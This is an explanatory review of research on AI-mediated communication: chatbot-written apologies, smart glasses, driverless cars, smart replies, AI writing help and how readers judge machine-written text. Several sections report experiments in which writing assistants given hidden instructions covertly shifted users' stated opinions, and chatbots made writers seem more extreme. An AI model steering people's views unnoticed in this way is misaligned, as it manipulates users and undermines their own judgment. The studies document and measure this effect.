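# How AI in Messaging Tools, Smart Glasses and Driverless Cars Changes the Way People Communicate

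## What it means for AI to stand between people

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. Examples range from autocorrect to an email that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request. Smart glasses and driverless cars raise closely related questions. The glasses put some combination of camera, microphones, speakers, display and AI assistant on the face of one person in a conversation, and the cars have no driver for other road users to look at. In each setting, people lose some of the cues they used to read in one another, or have to interpret them differently.

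In the autumn of 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, accused dozens of students in an introductory data science course of faking their attendance. When students began apologizing by email, Flanagan at first thought they were owning up, as Vigdor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *Their professors caught them cheating*. Then a second email arrived with the same sincere apology, and a third. AI had written them, according to the professors, who read the identical messages aloud in a lecture hall on October 17. Any one of these emails might have seemed sincere on its own. The professors could not tell from the text which students had hardly thought about what they had done and which were really sorry and only wanted help with the wording.

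In the second scene, two friends are talking at a café table, and one of them is wearing smart glasses. His eyes drift slightly to one side. She cannot tell whether he is thinking or reading something on the lens, or whether the camera is on, a worry at least as old as Google Glass, the head-mounted computer that Google released to early testers in 2013. She also cannot be sure that his last remark was his own. Researchers have staged something similar. *A truly human interface* (2015) introduced the "echoborg" experiments, in which a person secretly received a chatbot's words and repeated them aloud, in real time, to someone sitting opposite. According to *The Body That Speaks*, a later review of the method, people who talked with an echoborg for ten minutes did not notice that a machine was supplying the words. They did notice something odd, but tended to conclude that the person had a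 personality disorder or was putting on an act. The chatbot, Cleverbot, was poor at conversation, and a modern language model's replies would seem far less odd.

In the third scene, a pedestrian waits at a crossing without traffic lights as a car approaches and slows a little. She might look for a driver's face, a nod or a wave, but the front seat is empty. She does not know whether the car's sensors have detected her, or whether it is slowing for her or for the junction behind her. With no driver to notice her hesitation, the car's software has to infer it from where she stands and how she moves.

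### The 2020 definition

Hancock, Naaman and Levy give the usual definition of the field in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). It covers exchanges between people through a medium, such as email or video, in which software acts for one of them by changing, adding to or writing messages to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. They use "AI" broadly, for any system that takes in information and acts to get the best expected outcome, however it reasons. Autocorrect therefore counts, although they say it would be absurd to put a notice on every autocorrected message.

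A definition this wide needs some way to tell its cases apart, and Hancock and colleagues supply six dimensions:

- Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from fixing a spelling error to producing the whole message.
- Media type is the form of the message: text, audio or video. Naaman, in *My AI must have been broken*, a later talk on the subject, gives the example of an audio filter that shifts a speaker's accent.
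- Synchronicity is whether the exchange happens live, as in a video call with a filter on the speaker's face, or with a delay, as in email.
- Optimization goal is the effect the AI is trying to produce, such as making the sender seem attractive, trustworthy, funny or dominant.
- Autonomy is how far the AI can act without the sender's supervision. A person who picks one of three replies that Gmail suggests keeps most of the control. A person whose software carries on a dating conversation alone has given most of it up.
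- Role orientation is whose side the AI is on. It may help the sender write, or help the receiver judge, for instance by estimating whether the sender is lying.

The three scenes fall in quite different places.

| Dimension | Chatbot apology | Conversation with smart glasses | Driverless car at a crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | High: the chatbot writes the whole text | Anything from nothing (the camera records) to high (the wearer repeats suggested words) | No human message to change |
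| Media type | Text | Speech, with text or sound that only the wearer gets | Movement, lights, sounds |
| Synchronicity | Delayed | Live | Live |
| Optimization goal | Forgiveness | A good answer, a remembered name | Safe passage, with no sender's social goal |
| Autonomy | Low: the student asks for the text and sends it | Low while the wearer decides what to say | High: nobody at the wheel approves each move |
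| Role orientation | Sender | Either: it can suggest words to the wearer or translate the partner's | Neither |

Researchers still use this definition. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) applies it to teachers' feedback and letters to parents, where the sender speaks for a school as well as for herself. The definition fits less well when people ask AI what they should bring up with someone, and how, and then write the message themselves. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) treats this as a separate category, "AI-guided communication", because the user controls the wording. Some participants felt that the advice had made them more empathetic, and some worried about losing what was distinctive about them. A receiver would have a hard time detecting this kind of help, since the sender writes every word.

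### Where the definition stops

Hancock and colleagues exclude machines that represent no other person, so asking Siri or Alexa a question counts as human–machine communication. They also exclude feed ranking, email filters and friend suggestions, which influence who hears from whom but do not change the message. Including every such algorithm would make the field too large to study.

Whether an exchange counts as human–machine communication or AI-mediated communication depends on whom the machine speaks for, not on how it is built. A chatbot that answers a voter's questions about a tax form is an example of human–machine communication, but if a candidate uses the same chatbot to hold thousands of conversations in her name, that is AI-mediated communication. Smart glasses can switch between the two from minute to minute. A wearer who asks them to identify a building is communicating with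 a machine, but when he lets them suggest a reply to his friend, the glasses mediate between two people.

Strictly speaking, a driverless car is a case of human–machine communication, because it has no driver to represent and does not communicate on behalf of its passengers, who may be looking at their phones. It belongs with the other two cases because it replaces an exchange between two people, the driver and the pedestrian, and because the pedestrian still comes to the kerb with habits she learned from dealing with human drivers.

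The two sides of this boundary have separate literatures. Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, set out an agenda for the human–machine side, covering how people understand a device as a communicator, how they relate to it and, through it, to themselves and others, and how the line between human and machine changes. Traffic researchers came to the problem from a different starting point. They have long studied how human road users interact, but Markkula, Madigan, Nathanael and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, found that the field lacked shared models and terms for these interactions, which made it harder to specify what an automated vehicle should be able to do.

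### Cues, and why effort is evidence

A cue is anything that a person reads as evidence of another's intention, attention or character, such as a choice of words, a glance or a car slowing down. To measure the strength of a cue, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how likely a warm person would be to send a certain message, and how likely a cold person would be, each on a scale from 1 to 9. They then divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, which makes the message fairly good evidence of warmth, while a result of 0.5 means that the message is no evidence either way. This measure can distinguish a cue that has become weaker from one that now counts against the sender. That distinction matters for interpreting the disclosure penalty, which is the fall in a receiver's opinion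 of a sender who is known to have used AI.

Words are a weak cue when the speaker has a reason to lie, and economists call such words "cheap talk". Someone who plans to repeat an offence can say "I'm sorry, I won't do that again" as easily as someone who does not. For this reason, *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, a paper on why people accept apologies, does not count the phrase alone as a costly signal. The theory of costly signals explains what would count. Michael Spence introduced it in economics in 1973, and Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument in biology two years later. When wild dogs approach, some gazelles spend energy leaping high into the air. The dogs chase these gazelles less, apparently because only a strong animal can spare the energy.

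Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply this to thinking. A signal separates two kinds of people if sending it brings a net gain to one kind and a net loss to the other. For an apology, the condition is

*value of forgiveness to the insincere < cost of apologizing < value of forgiveness to the sincere*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forgiveness is worth 10 to a person who wants to keep a friendship and 3 to a person who expects to do the same thing again, and that working out a proper apology takes effort equal to 5 on the same scale. Only the first person will apologize, so a friend who receives an apology learns that the sender wants to keep the friendship. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 1, both will apologize, and the friend can no longer tell from an apology which kind of person sent it, even though it may well be better written than before.

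Wojtowicz and DeDeo think a good apology must show knowledge as well as effort. The person apologizing has to say what happened, who suffered and how, which is hard to do without understanding it. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that seems to have taken little effort. A chatbot with a decent prompt can simulate both effort and knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the damage to be worst where people, unlike old friends, have little other evidence about each other, such as between strangers, in hiring or in dating.

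Some evidence suggests that people treat effort as a sign of sincerity. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* (Lev‐Ari, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which an apology seemed more sincere if the offender had paid to send it, or had delivered it by turning up at an early class they were not enrolled in. Lev‐Ari's own studies looked at wording. She compared 50 public apologies on social media, half of them by celebrities, with ten other posts by each author, and found that the words in the apologies were almost a letter longer on average. Then 49 British participants ranked sentences that meant nearly the same thing, and they judged the versions with longer words more apologetic, so "I did not mean to respond in a confrontational manner" ranked above the same sentence ending "in a hostile way".

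The effect is small, and formality might account for part of it, since people also use long words when they want to sound proper. Still, it suggests that readers can easily be fooled about how much effort a writer made. Lev-Ari used ChatGPT to generate the alternative wordings, and it could produce the long words as easily as the short ones.

Other kinds of effort are harder to fake. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten note, which takes longer than a text message and is easier to verify. Naaman suggests that designers of these systems could build tools that signal effort. Such a tool would have to show work that the sender actually did, or it would become another signal that takes little effort to send.

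### Attention, self-disclosure and privacy

Two people share attention when both attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Face to face, much of the evidence for this comes from where people look. Eye contact quickly shows each person that the other is aware of them at that moment. Friends use it to time their turns in conversation, and pedestrians sometimes seek it from drivers. A display that only the wearer can see makes gaze harder to interpret, because the other person can see the wearer's eyes without knowing what the wearer is looking at.

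Self-disclosure means revealing personal information about oneself to another person. It is one way people become close, usually by taking turns, with each disclosure inviting another. (AI disclosure is a separate matter and means telling the receiver that AI helped to produce a message.) People decide how much to reveal partly by judging who is listening and what will happen to what they say. Both judgments become harder when there is a microphone on the table or in someone's glasses.

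The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not on whether the information is secret or the place is public. Suppose the woman in the café tells her friend that she is looking for another job, and his glasses send a transcript to the company that makes them. She spoke on the understanding that he would remember it roughly and keep it mostly to himself, but now a company holds her exact words on terms she never saw. On Nissenbaum's account, that change violates the woman's privacy, even though she chose to speak in a public place, and even if her employer never finds out and no harm follows.

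### What the different kinds of study can show

A vignette experiment asks people to imagine a situation and varies one detail between groups, so it can isolate the effect of that detail, but it records reactions to an imagined person and not behaviour toward a real one. A field study observes people with real technology in ordinary life, so it shows what they actually do, but it often cannot establish that the technology was the cause. In a Wizard-of-Oz study a hidden person plays the part of the machine, so participants react to something that they take for real, even if nobody has built it yet, but the study cannot show how a real machine would fail, and it needs a human operator for every session. (The echoborg turns this around, with a machine behind a person.)

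In *Methodological Middle Spaces*, Aghajari, Baumer and colleagues (2023) describe the choice of research method as a trade-off between realism, control and scale. They argue that researchers should give up a little of each instead of perfecting two and losing the third. They are particularly wary of vignettes and screenshots because participants' answers may reveal more about their general opinion of AI than about how AI affects a conversation.

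Much of the research on AI-written messages relies on vignettes. In the first experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, 119 people imagined that a friend called John had apologized to them, or blamed them, over a neighbourhood event that went badly. For half of them, the message ended with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. Real messages seldom include such a note. Zhu and Molnar designed their experiment to address this problem. Some of their 647 participants were told whether a person or an AI had written an email, some were told only that they could not be sure, and some, like most people reading their email, were told nothing about AI.

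## How AI writing help changes what people say

Researchers can study how AI affects the sender of a message by giving people a working tool, rather than asking them to imagine using one. They can then log every keystroke and compare the results with what other people write unaided. The effects they have found depend a good deal on how much of the writing the tool does.

### What the tool does and what it leaves to the sender

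| Kind of help | What the tool receives | What it produces | What the sender can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested reply | The incoming message | A few short, likely answers | Tap one, or type |
| Completion | The text so far, plus any hidden instruction | A likely continuation, from a few words to a couple of sentences | Accept it, edit it or type on |
| Rewriting | A full draft and a request such as "improve this" | A new version of the draft | Edit it, ask again or keep the draft |
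| Writing from a prompt | A few points, or only an opinion | The whole text, including reasons the sender never gave | Edit it, ask again or discard it |

A tool that suggests replies estimates what people usually type in response to similar messages, so it tends to offer common answers. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports that 12% of Gmail messages in 2017 came from such suggestions.

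In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a text-completion tool on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the editor sent her text to the model, and a suggested continuation began to appear about 1.5 seconds after she had stopped typing. She could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing. The model also received an instruction hidden from the writer, which whoever runs such a tool can use to steer the text.

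Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot that rewrites a draft or writes from a prompt doesn't simply choose the most likely next words. Raters may prefer text that sounds well informed, confident or upbeat. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say this training is the most likely reason chatbots change how a writer comes across.

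The sender can still correct the AI's text, but often does not. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political propositions each, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they preferred the chatbot's paragraph to their own. Since they had already written their own, they can hardly have chosen the chatbot's to save effort. People would probably edit more when more is at stake, such as in a letter to a landlord.

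In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens before that final check. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a short text with a completion tool, replaying each session on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Typically, a suggestion appeared while the writer was still working out what to say. The writer stopped thinking about their own next point and judged whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort. If they kept it, they adapted it to their own voice and experience. One participant, a trained writer, started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

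The logs fit this account. Writers with the tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, after roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had a suggestion on screen for about 110 of those 249 seconds. If the tool had been running for the unaided writers, their pauses would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds, so the assisted writers apparently spent much of the difference reading and judging suggestions. The people in the interviews still felt fully in control because they could reject or change anything, although they could not choose which ideas the tool showed them.

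### The smart-reply experiments

Hohenstein and colleagues ran two randomized experiments in their own chat application. They registered the plan for the first in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so their results describe an older form of AI writing help, a row of short phrases that a person could tap to send.

In the first experiment, 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon platform for small paid online tasks, had to agree on the three best ways for the platform to deal with unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly gave suggestions from Google's reply model to both people in a pair, one or neither. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggestions or which incoming messages were smart replies. The average conversation lasted just under seven minutes and had 21 messages. Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent.

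Participants with suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The more a participant believed that their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant the partner seemed, and the less close the participant felt to them. But participants were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Partners who actually sent more smart replies seemed more cooperative, and participants felt closer to them.

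For this last result, Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment as what economists call an instrumental variable, because friendlier people might use more smart replies to begin with, which would skew a comparison of heavy and light users. Having suggestions available made people send more smart replies. If their partners then rated them more highly, and if availability could affect the ratings only through the smart replies sent, the smart replies must have caused the difference. The second condition is open to doubt, since someone who sees suggestions might also phrase her own messages differently. However, having suggestions did not significantly change the tone of what people typed by hand, which eases this concern somewhat. The researchers also left out six pairs who did little but tap suggestions, so the result applies to people who mixed smart replies with their own words.

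The evidence that Google's smart replies make people write more positively is weaker. In the first experiment, people whose partners sent more smart replies wrote more positively themselves, even in messages they typed by hand. In the second, another 291 pairs got either Google's suggestions, only positive ones (such as "I like it"), only negative ones (such as "I don't get it") or none, and a program scored the emotional tone of each conversation. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive or Google suggestions did, but conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none. When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences between the groups nearly disappeared, which seems to conflict with the first experiment's result for hand-typed messages.

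The shift in tone is easier to see with models that write whole paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues showed both versions of their paragraphs to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. On scales from 0 to 100, AI-assisted writers seemed more optimistic by 9.6 points, more confident by 7.8 and friendlier by 4.5, and readers found their paragraphs more informative by 23.4. Another 802 readers played a game with real money. They could pass any part of 20 pence to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could send some back. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. The central finding from the smart-reply experiments, that unnoticed AI help improves the receiver's opinion of the sender, seems to hold for much more powerful tools, at least between strangers. The effect may differ when receivers know of or suspect the help.

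### Drift toward the assistant's opinion

A tool that changes what people write might also change what they think. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had a text-completion tool whose suggestions argued for one side, regardless of the participant's own views. The researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media was good (or bad). Its suggestions still agreed with participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested took the intended side.

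People who wrote with an assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good for society. An assistant critical of social media had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant shifted attitudes slightly in its own direction, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

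Laziness explains only part of the shift in the writing. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure participants' opinions before the experiment, for fear that people would stick to whatever they had first said. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two more experiments with a total of 2,582 people, as Dolan reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a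 point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Participants who instead read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing moved less. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

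People whom Williams-Ceci and colleagues told about the bias, either before or straight after writing, shifted as much as the others, although the researchers had expected a warning to help. Even the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions shifted, but they were not a random sample and may have differed from the control group from the start. Nobody knows yet whether the effect lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

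The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that an assistant can influence which topics people write about even when they reject its text. One participant, whose assistant was too positive about social media, began to argue against its points and so wrote about the topics it had raised. Another said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the tool. In the logs, people who saw more suggestions on a topic wrote more about it, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the suggestions people accepted. This correlation alone proves little, because a completion tool continues what the writer has begun, and the writer may have raised the topic first. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. Compared with unaided writers, people given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those given the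 favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

All of these assistants were designed to be one-sided, which ordinary writing tools are not supposed to be. The chatbots that Röttger and colleagues tested were not told to favour a side, but they distorted writers' opinions in a different way, making them appear more extreme than the writers' own paragraphs suggested, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most writers said they would not want this, but pop-up warnings did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Warnings had also failed in the opinion experiments.

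Röttger and colleagues then tried to correct the exaggeration. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. When they had the model produce several versions and automatically picked the one closest to the writer's own position, the exaggeration fell by about 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so toning down the extremity also removes some of what writers like. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has little reason to tone it down.

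### Convergence of style across cultures

Röttger and colleagues also found that AI-assisted writers seemed more alike to readers, whose impressions varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities they rated. This was partly because the chatbots changed weak writing most. Writers rated near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those near the top gained 2.6.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied whose style AI-assisted writing converges on. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got suggested completions of up to ten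 words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, yet its most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas. Adding "Give American suggestions" to the prompt in a trial run made little difference, because the model already tended to do so. The model adapted once a writer mentioned something Indian, but a person who typed "My favourite food is" and paused might see "pizza" before mentioning anything Indian.

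Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had AI suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues measured this by converting each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They also read the essays for cultural references. The foods people named changed, and Indian participants who kept to Indian subjects tended to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might.

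The Indian participants also got less out of the tool. Both groups wrote faster with it, the Indians by 35% and the Americans by 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the Indians took 53% of their text from suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans, and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. They also had to alter suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

The study is small. The essays by the 24 Indians who wrote unaided form 1,104 pairs, but each essay appears in 23 of them, so the sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. The Indian participants did paid tasks in English on an international platform, so they were probably more used to American ways of writing than most people in India. The effect on others could be greater. The experiment does not show whether people keep writing this way once the suggestions stop.

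### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Researchers can look for such a lasting effect in people's speech. ChatGPT uses some words, most famously "delve", much more often than people used to. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) searched for these words in podcasts and in 360,445 talks from the YouTube channels of 20,622 research institutions.

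Words can become popular without AI, so a rise in "delve" alone would not show that ChatGPT caused it. Yakura and colleagues therefore used a method called synthetic control. They combined other words into a mixture whose frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release, then used the mixture to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. In the academic talks, "delve" rose above this estimate after the release. To see how often such a gap arises by chance, they ran the same procedure on each comparison word, and only about one in a hundred diverged as much from its own estimate (p = 0.010). "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also rose significantly after the release, and "delve" followed the same pattern in the podcasts.

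This largely rules out ordinary language change. If a word had already been growing more common, its estimate would have risen too, and coincidence is unlikely to explain why several words that ChatGPT uses especially often became more common after its release. It is much harder to tell how the words got into people's speech. Academics often read from notes or a script, and if a chatbot helped write the script, "delve" in a talk may be AI text read aloud. The podcasts are better evidence because they are mostly conversation, though hosts may script their introductions. A speaker might also pick up the word from papers or colleagues without ever having used a chatbot, which would be an indirect effect of AI.

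Researchers cannot distinguish between these routes using word frequencies across a whole population. They would need recordings of the same people over several years, along with records of their chatbot use, or an experiment that gave people chatbots with different vocabularies and recorded their conversations some weeks later. For now, AI is the most likely origin of the rise in these words, but the idea that using a chatbot changes how a person talks remains a plausible guess.

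### Asking AI what to say

Some people ask AI for advice on what to say, then write the message themselves. *From Content to Strategy*, a study of these users, drew on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese. They usually began by describing a situation and asking what the other person might be thinking or feeling. They then asked what to do, or rehearsed the conversation. At work, they were happy to let AI write the message, since it only had to be polite and free of errors. With friends, partners and parents, they mostly used the AI's ideas but not its wording, which they found machine-like.

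Participants compared AI with the people they might otherwise have asked. They said friends took their side too readily, grew impatient or were owed a favour afterwards. One woman, called Coco in the study, had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and her parents' reaction had felt like blame. A chatbot suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later told them how she had felt, and they were understanding. The advice led her to confide in them more than she used to, although the chatbot wrote none of what she told them.

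Participants valued AI as a neutral third party, but it had heard only one side. The chatbot could not know what Coco's parents meant, though its kind interpretation seems to have been right. A few participants suspected that its tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems. About half thought the advice had done little or nothing for their relationships, yet most of this group kept using AI, partly because it calmed them down. Those who found it most helpful tended to use it less over time, some because they felt they had learned what they could from it and others because they feared depending on it. The researchers did not interview the other people in these relationships.

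In romantic relationships, people often leave the wording to AI as well. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in messages between partners. They distinguish the work of feeling something from "articulation labor", the work of putting it into words that a partner can accept. Many users said they did the feeling themselves and delegated only the articulation to AI, because they already felt sorry but could not say so without sounding defensive.

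The two kinds of work are not always separate. One user could not tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT replied with a question. Others pasted in a partner's message to find out what it meant, so AI shaped their view of the partner before they started writing a reply. One woman uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship, and the model's response described her boyfriend as the better communicator. Uploading the history is questionable by the standard of contextual integrity, because he had written those messages to her and not to a technology company.

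Wang and Luppi call the result a "covert triad", a relationship in which two people seem to be talking alone while a third party, known to only one of them, helps decide what gets said. One recipient found that the long emotional messages had all started to sound identical, a sameness that other researchers have measured. Wang and Luppi's collection cannot show how common any of this is, and search phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" were bound to turn up secrecy and quarrels. The collection also includes a couple who used ChatGPT's voice mode together to "translate" each side of a recurring argument about chores, and found that it helped.

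### Less anxiety, better English

For many senders, the main benefit of AI help is that it makes difficult messages easier to write. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI help reduced people's anxiety about expressing emotion and getting cultural nuances right. In the paper's own study, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in more constructive terms. Most felt less negative emotion afterwards. They also felt that the new version was less their own and less true to who they were, though closer to the person they wanted to be. These texts were private, and the same loss of ownership and authenticity might do more harm in a message to someone else, such as an apology or a condolence note. In other research the paper reviews, people felt less accountable when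 AI-assisted communication went wrong, and blamed the AI.

People writing in a second language may gain the most from AI help. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, it roughly quadrupled the odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker, and it raised the odds of seeming better educated by even more. For someone applying for a job or disputing a bill in a foreign country, that could remove a disadvantage. The benefit may not last for job applicants, because fluency is no longer a useful cue once every applicant has it. Röttger and colleagues think some employers may already be turning from written applications to other evidence. If that includes a live interview, applicants who write well only with AI will face the language barrier there.

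## How readers judge messages a machine may have written

A fluent job application stops impressing employers only if they realize that AI could have written it. Readers' beliefs about who or what wrote a message are therefore worth studying separately from AI's effects on the text. In the earliest experiments, researchers showed people ordinary human writing and told them that a machine had produced it.

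### The Replicant Effect

In 2019, Jakesch, French and colleagues published three experiments on Airbnb host profiles in a paper subtitled *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*. Real hosts had written every profile, so the ratings could reflect readers' beliefs about AI but not the quality of its writing.

In the first experiment, 389 Americans each rated ten short profiles on whether the host would keep a clean home, care about a guest's needs and deal honestly. One group believed the hosts had written the profiles themselves. The other watched a ten-second video of an AI system turning a host's Facebook page into a profile, and a label on each profile reminded them of the system. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64 out of 100. Participants were paying attention to the profiles, since they gave much higher scores to the five that people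 in an earlier study had trusted than to the five those people had distrusted.

In the other two experiments, participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. They trusted a host less if a label attributed the profile to AI, or if they suspected that AI had written it. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Participants tended to suspect the same profiles, so they seem to have shared an idea of what AI writing looks like, although humans had written all the profiles they suspected.

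The effect probably needs a mixed set because some hosts then appear to have made an effort that others avoided. In the first experiment, the website offered its AI to every host, so using it revealed nothing about any one of them. An ordinary inbox is also a mixed set. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists later studies that found the same loss of trust in chats, online dating and email. It also appeared in the smart-reply experiments, where people thought worse of a partner they suspected of using AI, even though actual use made them think better of the partner.

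### Rules for spotting AI text

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, dating sites and professional profiles. Some came from real websites and others from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Paying them for correct answers did not help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right.

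Participants scored no better than chance, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would explain. They were apparently following shared rules that didn't work. The researchers compared the features that made people suspect AI with those that AI text really had.

| Feature of the text | What readers took it as a sign of | What it was a sign of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
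| Grammatical problems | AI | A human writer |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A human writer |
| First-person wording, family topics | A human writer | Neither |
| Greater length, a focus on the past | A human writer | Neither |

If participants had looked only for nonsense and repetition, they could have been right 58.8% of the time. Their other rules cancelled out this small advantage. Newer models write far less nonsense, so even the one sound rule is probably much less useful now.

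Bad rules also make readers easy to fool. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman trained a program to predict which texts people would take for human-written, then used it to select from the AI's output. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. The AI didn't need to improve for this to work, since even a mention of family makes a text seem more human.

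In Lev-Ari's study, long words made an apology seem more sincere, but here readers took them as a sign of AI. Choosing a longer word to show care might therefore help or hurt the writer, depending on whether the reader is thinking about AI.

People have not become better at recognizing AI-written text as models have improved. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two current models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The 214 participants made 856 judgments, of which 49.1% were correct and 13.2% were "don't know". They recognized 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the AI-altered ones, because they tended to assume that a person had written each post. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognize. Readers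 identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 41.1% of the posts revised with nearly the same prompt but without that request.

### The disclosure penalty

Readers can seldom tell from the text whether AI was used, so they mostly learn it from the sender or from someone who has found out. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that trust fell every time people learned of AI use (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

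Participants who knew AI well and used it frequently also lost trust. Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, but trust still fell. It fell most when a third party exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty in a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), using the sociological idea of legitimacy. An action is legitimate if people see it as appropriate in its setting. Their example is a human resources manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. ChatGPT may have made her faster and more objective, but her colleagues expect a person to make such judgments.

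According to Schilke and Reimann, three doubts follow, each leading to the next. Her colleagues first notice that this is not how people normally do the job. They then question her commitment, because handing the work to a machine looks like taking the easy way out. Finally, they doubt that the shortlist is authentic, meaning that it reflects her own judgment and values, and so they trust her less. Schilke and Reimann found these concerns in written interviews, and the ratings in a vignette experiment and a replication fitted the sequence. The ratings cannot prove the order, though, because a person who has stopped trusting the manager for any reason might rate her lower on all three.

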